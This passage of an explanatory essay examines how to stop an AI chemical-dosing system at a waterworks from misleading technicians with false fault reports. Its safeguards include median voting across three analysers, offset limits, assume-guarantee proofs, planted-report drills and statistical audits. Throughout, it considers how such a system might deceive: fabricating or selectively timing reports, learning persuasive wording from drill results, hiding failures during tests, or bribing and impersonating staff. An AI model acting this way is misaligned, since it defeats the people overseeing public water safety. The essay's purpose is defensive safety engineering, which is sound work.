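| Dependence | a | Chance that the second person fails if the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | About 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

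Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely, and with complete dependence the second person adds no protection. Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between tasks that are close in time and space, and between people with similar status, training and responsibilities. They advise analysts who can't decide between two levels of dependence to use the higher one.

The values of *a* have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann considered setting low dependence at about 25 per cent, but rejected this because the results were too far from independence. They chose 5 per cent because it gave answers that seemed more realistic, and they called their values interim. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

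Yang and Park's preliminary estimates are higher. They studied students starting up a simulated nuclear plant and estimated dependence of 20 to 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and the same person performed both actions in a pair. Every pair they list had at least one trial in which both actions failed, and pairs without such a trial would have given lower estimates.

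The equations describe error but not persuasion. Two people with the same training may make the same mistake even though nobody designed the training to mislead them, whereas a false report can be written to mislead them both.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model that fits this case better. It concerns software flaws that get past both a builder and a tester, but it also works for two technicians who read the same report. If f₁ and f₂ are the chances that each technician believes a particular false report, then

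chance that both believe it = mean(f₁) × mean(f₂) + cov(f₁, f₂).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the reports that fool one technician also tend to fool the other.

Suppose 90 per cent of false reports are clumsy, and each technician believes 1 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are convincing, and each technician believes 41 per cent of those. Each technician then believes 5 per cent of false reports overall. If their errors were independent, both would believe the same false report 0.25 per cent of the time. They actually both believe it about 1.7 per cent of the time, even if they never speak to each other. If the system learns which reports are convincing and sends only those, this rises to about 17 per cent.

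A second technician is even less independent if they read the first one's conclusion before testing. The check is more reliable if the second technician sees neither the report nor the first result, and brings a different kit with a standard from a different batch. The system then has no message that could persuade the second technician, but the check could still fail if both technicians' training contained the same mistake.

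### Three engines and the same missing part

On 5 May 1983, a maintenance mistake disabled all three engines of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984). Each engine had a magnetic probe that collected metal particles from the oil, because such particles can be an early sign of damage. Mechanics regularly replaced the probes so that a specialist could inspect the old ones.

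The mechanics usually took new probes from a cabinet in the foreman's office, and those probes already had the seals that keep oil from leaking. That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic got three probes from the stock room. These probes had no seals, but tags on their packages marked them as serviceable. He installed two and gave the third to a colleague. Both assumed that the seals were there. They turned each engine over for about 10 seconds and saw no leak, and one of them signed for all the work.

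The aircraft left Miami with 172 people on board. When the oil pressure fell in one engine, the crew shut it down and turned back. Then the gauges correctly showed no oil in any of the three engines. The crew thought the gauges must be faulty, and the captain later put the chance of all three engines losing their oil at "one in millions". The other two engines stopped, and the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed in Miami, and nobody was hurt.

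The three oil leaks had the same cause; three independent leaks would have been extremely unlikely. Splitting the work between two mechanics did not help, because both used parts from the same source and made the same assumption. The leak check came after the work, as a good check should, but was too short to reveal the problem. Eastern later required mechanics to turn over each engine for at least 30 seconds.

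If one technician calibrated all three of a waterworks' analysers on the same morning with the same standard solution, a mislabelled standard could make all three wrong by the same amount, and people would find their agreement reassuring. Using different technicians, dates and standards makes a shared error less likely, but it costs more and leaves the analysers less uniform.

The accident also shows a risk of frequent maintenance. Before September 1981, Eastern replaced the probes about every 90 flight hours. The engine's manufacturer then recommended more frequent inspections because of engine failures, and Eastern shortened the interval to about 22 hours. The airline estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 probes since October 1981, and there had been 12 earlier incidents involving oil leaks from the probes or seals. If all 12 happened during that period, the rate was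 roughly one incident per 8,000 replacements. Even a rate that low can lead to repeated incidents when mechanics replace the probes on every engine every few days.

### Equipment shared with the party under inspection

Nuclear inspectors also must trust instruments at sites run by somebody else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it sometimes shares measuring equipment with a plant's operator. Under these joint-use arrangements, only the IAEA may approve and install upgrades and software patches. The joint-use agreement should also settle how calibration and routine maintenance will work. The operator may receive some data late or not at all.

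Inspectors must be able to defend their conclusions. The IAEA says that without adequate protection for the equipment and data, the only valid answer to whether anyone has tried to tamper with them is "I don't know". That protection inconveniences the operator because, as Tolk, Merkle and Aparo write in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, it requires inspectors to have direct physical and electronic access to the equipment and severely limits access for others. The IAEA also warns that joint use may cause operational problems if equipment fails.

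The AI system at the waterworks is in a similar position to the plant operator, because it needs the analyser for dosing while people need the same analyser to judge safety. The waterworks could copy the IAEA's practice by reserving upgrades and calibration for an outside inspectorate. It could also install a second analyser whose readings the system never receives, which would make it harder for the system to invent a fault report that matched both instruments.

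The IAEA's protections mainly cover the equipment and its data. They can show that a reading came unaltered from the right analyser, but not that the inspector who calibrated it had good reason to change the offset. An outside inspectorate would still depend on its own staff, though they might have less contact with the system and less reason to keep the plant running.

### Making a wrong offset harmless

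A plant can also be designed so that the water stays safe after a technician makes a mistake. In a conservative mode, for example, software outside the AI system's control lowers the target reading from 3.5 to 2.5 mg/L after any adjustment and keeps it there until an independent check passes. If a technician has wrongly lowered the offset by 1 mg/L, the water then settles at 3.5 mg/L instead of the 4.5 mg/L it would reach without this mode. For this to work, the target plus the largest possible error must stay below 4 mg/L.

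Lower doses control microbes less well, so the plant couldn't stay in this mode indefinitely. The mode could also discourage honest fault reports, because a system rewarded for holding the reading at 3.5 would lose reward each time a true report led to a repair. The plant could address this by leaving maintenance periods out of the reward. A system rewarded for using less chlorine would instead have a reason to report faults constantly.

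Physical limits work at all times. A smaller dosing pump would cap the chlorine whatever anyone believed, but, as noted earlier, it would leave less capacity for emergencies. The plant could limit the offset instead. Let e be the analyser's total error, which is its drift plus its offset. If the system holds the reading at 3.5, the true concentration is

c = 3.5 − e.

If the drift and the offset each stay within ±0.2 mg/L, e can't fall below −0.4, so c can't rise above 3.9. The limit must apply to the total offset rather than to each change, because otherwise five changes of −0.2 could add up to −1.

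This proof assumes nothing about what technicians believe, but it does assume that the drift stays within 0.2 mg/L, so somebody must test for larger drift and replace the analyser when necessary. The EPA method's tolerance is too wide for this test, because 15 per cent of 3.5 mg/L is more than 0.5 mg/L. A false report could also lead the plant to replace a sound analyser with one the supplier had calibrated badly.

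Another design uses three analysers and controls the dose by their median, the middle of the three readings. If at least two analysers are accurate to within 0.1 mg/L, the median is too, because it can't fall outside the range of their readings. Holding the median at 3.5 mg/L therefore keeps the water between 3.4 and 3.6 mg/L, whatever a technician does to the third analyser.

| Analysers with an offset of −1 | Readings when the water is at 3.5 mg/L | Where the water settles |
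|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One | 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Two | 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 4.5 |

In general, 2f + 1 instruments can tolerate f wrong ones. With three analysers, people also need fault reports less, because they can see when one analyser disagrees with the other two.

The proof fails if two analysers are wrong at once. To reduce the risk, the plant could lock the other two offsets until an independent check confirms the first adjustment, but the lock would not prevent ordinary faults. If each analyser is independently faulty in 2 per cent of weeks, there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one of the other two is faulty in any given week. A system that could see all three readings might wait until one analyser started to read low, then file a false report about another.

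Physical limits depend least on a technician's judgement, but engineers still have to choose and maintain them. The other measures mostly rely instead on the people who set the calendar, prepare standards or carry out checks. These people may make fewer decisions than the technicians, have more time for each, and receive no messages from the system. But their mistakes can affect more instruments. A technician who believes a false report may set one offset wrongly, while a supplier who mislabels a batch of standard solution could cause errors in every analyser at the plant.

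## How could a claimed limit on influence be tested?

All of these procedures rely on a technician, manager or supplier rarely making mistakes. Engineers who want a proof have to state a maximum error rate. They can then prove that the plant is safe if maintainers stay within that rate, but the evidence that maintainers do so has to come from observing them.

### A proof with a condition attached

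In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers verify one part of a system on the assumption that the other parts behave in a stated way, then check the other parts separately. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives the example of a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. The sender's messages collide with probability below 0.1. If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts a message with probability at least 0.8, and if the channel does so, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. Engineers can combine these results to show that the whole system delivers a message with probability at least 0.7, without modelling all three parts at once.

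A waterworks version could use these statements:

- The reporting software delivers at most four reports a year.
- A technician who receives a false report makes an unneeded intervention with probability at most 0.0025.
- If both of these are true, the chance of an unneeded intervention from false reports in a year is below 1 per cent.

Engineers can prove the limit on reports from the software's code, and the conclusion follows by arithmetic. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) describes a method in which the verifier then checks each assumption against the rest of the system. The assumption about technicians would have to be checked against the technicians themselves, whose behavior can't be proved from code.

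As with the earlier interval model, the technicians don't have to behave consistently. Mertens and colleagues prove that assume-guarantee reasoning still works when each probability may vary within its interval depending on everything that has happened so far.

In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues tested what happens when an assumption about a person fails. They modeled an AI assistant that warns a pilot when a position sensor seems unreliable, and assumed that the pilot always answers. When they let the pilot stay silent, their software found that the design broke two requirements. One merely required an answer. The other limited how long an unreliable sensor could stay in use, and the software found a two-step sequence in which the aircraft kept using a bad sensor although a good one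 was available. The design also lets the assistant switch sensors itself if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds and the error is within a set threshold. At the waterworks, the no-write rule would forbid that remedy.

Engineers seldom state such assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical equipment. More than half of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned the mathematical model, and few concerned human behaviour, partly because they left out research on how people interact with such systems. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a way to build verified workflows for AI agents, does list human judgments among the things that "remain assumptions".

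### How many clean trials?

Suppose the plant sends technicians false reports and none of them leads to a wrong offset. If the true acceptance rate is h, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of h that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − h is about −h when h is small,

h ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if n is above 30. The table applies the rule, and the equivalent figures for one or two failures, to the rates that would keep the yearly chance of an unneeded intervention below 1 per cent.

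| Failures in n trials | Upper limit | Trials to support 0.0025 (four false reports a year) | Trials to support 0.0002 (weekly false reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1,200 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1,900 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2,500 | 31,500 |

The plant must choose the number of trials in advance. If it kept adding trials after each failure until it passed, it would have several chances to pass, and confidence in the limit would fall below 95 per cent.

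One plant could hardly run this many trials. At the rates used earlier, a plant with a hundred analysers receives about 145 genuine reports a year. If it planted one false report for every ten genuine ones, to avoid making technicians unusually suspicious, 1,200 trials would take more than 80 years and 15,000 trials would take about 1,000 years. A hundred similar plants could pool their results and finish 1,200 trials in about one year or 15,000 in about ten, but only if their technicians were alike.

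The trials must also be independent, and repeated trials of the same people are not. Suppose one technician in 20 across the industry accepts any well-written false report, and the rest accept none. The average acceptance rate is then 0.05, which is 20 times the target of 0.0025. But a random group of 20 technicians has a 36 per cent chance of including none of the gullible ones. Such a group could complete 1,200 trials, 60 each, without accepting a false report, and the next person the plant hired might still accept the first one they received.

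*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the plant's records capture only half of the wrong adjustments, the plant needs twice as many clean trials to support the same limit. Mistakes found by chance are a poor substitute for planned trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulatory guidance tells companies to apply the 3/n rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and not to estimate frequencies from voluntary reports.

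Some statisticians dislike the rule because it ignores prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the trials with existing knowledge, and warn that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a new procedure with no failures in 30 trials has an upper limit of about 10 per cent, while an old one with 50 failures in 1,000 has a limit of about 6 per cent. A manager who compared only the limits would keep the old procedure, although the new one may well be better. At the waterworks, however, the existing knowledge would come mostly from older AI systems, and using it means assuming that the new system is no more persuasive than they were.

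Testing each safeguard separately takes far fewer trials. If the plant can tolerate a wrong offset for up to two weeks, it can use the earlier limit of h × 0.01 for an offset that survives two weekly comparisons. An h of up to 0.25 would then meet the target of 0.0025. Eleven clean trials support an h of 0.25, and 29 support the 10 per cent miss rate that the limit assumes for each comparison, so 40 trials could replace 1,200 if the second comparison is just as likely to catch an offset that the first one missed. That would be false if the technician used the same faulty kit both times. Testing it would require wrong offsets that had already got past one comparison.

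### Trials with the wrong persuader

Even 15,000 clean trials would show only how technicians responded to the reports they saw. If human auditors wrote those reports, the trials would measure technicians' resistance to human auditors rather than to an AI system. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI models moved opinions about twice as far as professional canvassers did.

The plant could ask the dosing system to write the false reports instead, but the system might write weak ones. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper with Dalrymple, discuss this problem in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Ammann gives two reasons why tests alone are not enough. A system may avoid showing its failures during tests, and a powerful system may change the conditions it works in after deployment. One such change is that technicians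 have worked beside an accurate system for five years.

Having the most persuasive model available write the reports would be safer, but a more persuasive one may appear within months. David Dalrymple ran the Safeguarded AI research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that every leading model of the previous 12 months was more capable than he had expected. If people who follow the field closely underestimate the next model, a plant can't easily choose a safety margin for it. Unless engineers can show that a new version of the system is no more persuasive than the old one, the count of clean trials goes back to zero.

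Technicians may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Suppose they take a proper grab sample after 99.5 per cent of reports when they expect a test and after 90 per cent otherwise, and that when they skip the sample they defer to the report 35 per cent of the time, as in the dermatology study. They would accept 0.175 per cent of false reports during the trials, which meets the target of 0.25 per cent, but 3.5 per cent in ordinary work, which is 14 times the target.

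If the tests never stop, and neither the technicians nor the AI system can tell a test from a real report, the extra caution becomes part of the protection. The plant would then have to keep testing for as long as it relied on the result.

### Checks that continue after approval

When testers plant a false report, they know for certain that the right response is to leave the analyser alone. The reliance drills mentioned earlier work this way, but they don't show what effect the system has by staying silent or varying the dose.

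An auditor could look for those by comparing the number of interventions with the expected number of faults. With a hundred analysers, each faulty in 2 per cent of weeks, the plant should have about 104 faults a year, typically varying by about 10 either way. A year with 160 interventions would suggest that many were unneeded, and one with 60 would suggest that someone was missing faults or not reporting them. But four extra interventions would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, and even one wrong offset can put the water over the limit. The expected fault rate must also come from scheduled visits, because an estimate based on the system's own reports would rise with every false report.

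An auditor can learn more from the direction of the adjustments than from their number. If analysers are equally likely to drift high or low, ten adjustments in a row would all go the same way by chance only 0.2 per cent of the time. This check might catch selective reporting even if every report was true.

A laboratory can examine the parts that technicians remove. Suppose technicians replaced a part after each of the 278 reports in the earlier example. The laboratory would find about 35 per cent of the parts sound, or about 69 per cent if the system had also fabricated 300 reports. It could also judge individual cases, which isn't possible from a count alone. However, a changed offset leaves no part to examine, and a part with an intermittent fault may work on the bench, just as the Buncefield gauge was working each time the engineer left.

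Some assumptions are easier to monitor than a rate. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes software that checks assume-guarantee contracts while an AI agent is running, including whether the assumptions hold as well as the guarantees. At the waterworks, such software could flag the first offset that a technician entered without a recorded test result. It couldn't flag a breach of the 0.0025 limit from one accepted false report, because that acceptance might be the one in 400 that the limit allows.

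### Deceiving staff on purpose

A plant that uses planted reports has to lie to its own employees. A technician who fails a drill may feel humiliated or fear for their job, and one who has been fooled several times may start to ignore true reports. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, the testers did not know what the company was measuring, but they had nothing at stake.

The plant can reduce these harms by telling new technicians that drills happen, without giving dates, and by explaining each drill soon afterwards. It can use the results to improve the procedure and keep them out of personnel files. It should also ensure that drills can't alter a working analyser or take a technician away from a real emergency. Knowing that drills happen will make technicians somewhat more cautious, which affects the measurement, but hiding the whole programme would be hard to justify and probably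 impossible to keep up.

Such rules also limit what the drills can measure. In a drill, a decent employer would not threaten a technician's job, offer a bribe or impersonate a worried colleague, but an AI system might try any of these, so the measured rate would cover only the milder kinds of false report. If the dosing system can see the drill results, it could also learn which wording works. The drill records should therefore count as instruments, and the system should not be able to read them.

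### Does an assumption about people belong in a guarantee?

The best-known case against such guarantees is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). Dickson argues that a proof covers symbols and rules, not the physical world, where the danger lies. Engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely on Mars. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80 per cent.

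Dickson thinks people make the problem worse. The most serious threats from AI involve systems interacting with people, and he doesn't see how anyone could give strong guarantees about those interactions without precise models of bodies and minds. A project at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain. He adds that somebody would have to keep inspecting the real equipment to confirm that it matched the proof.

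A commenter on the post objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Proving a DNA synthesiser harmless to every human body would require an impossible simulation, but Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving narrower properties, such as that the machine can't make certain pathogens. The same reply applies to part of the waterworks, because we can prove that the median of three analysers is accurate whenever two of them are accurate without modelling anyone's mind.

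The assumption about technicians is harder to defend. A limit on their error rate can be true even if nobody can explain how a technician's brain produces any single decision, but someone still has to show that the limit is high enough. Some defenders of guaranteed-safe AI concede that their approach is less suited to problems where the outcome depends on individuals whose differences don't average out. Twenty technicians at one plant are a clear example.

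Ammann compares the aim with the history of bridges. In the 1870s, she says, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, but engineers can now state a very small probability of collapse for a given load. Goldhaber likewise describes guarantees for a particular system in a particular setting, such as a power network. The comparison is fair for pumps and pipes, but less so for a persuasive system because, unlike a bridge's load, the system might change in response to the inspection report.

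Defenders can argue more strongly that it is useful to write assumptions down. A plant without a proof also relies on technicians to resist false reports, but nobody there has said how often they must do so. Once engineers write 0.0025, an inspector can ask to see the 1,200 trials. However, managers may remember the word "guaranteed" and forget the condition. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification and favours trying many approaches, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it. Dickson would find the claims much more reasonable if researchers offered only rough estimates of failure rates. A limit based on trials with people is an estimate of that kind.

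ARIA's programme has moved towards the defenders' emphasis on explicit assumptions. Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. She also wants monitoring that compares observations with the model while a system runs. One kind of specification she describes sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which resembles a limit on influence with silence as the baseline.

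Her list of possible applications includes water and wastewater operations, but the programme is focusing on cybersecurity for now. ARIA reports on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it has cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical equipment, and has since committed £22 million to eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty in modelling people, so the change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson.

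One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Engineers can learn from such interviews which checks people say they make, but they would need trials to measure how often a convincing false report leads someone to skip a check.
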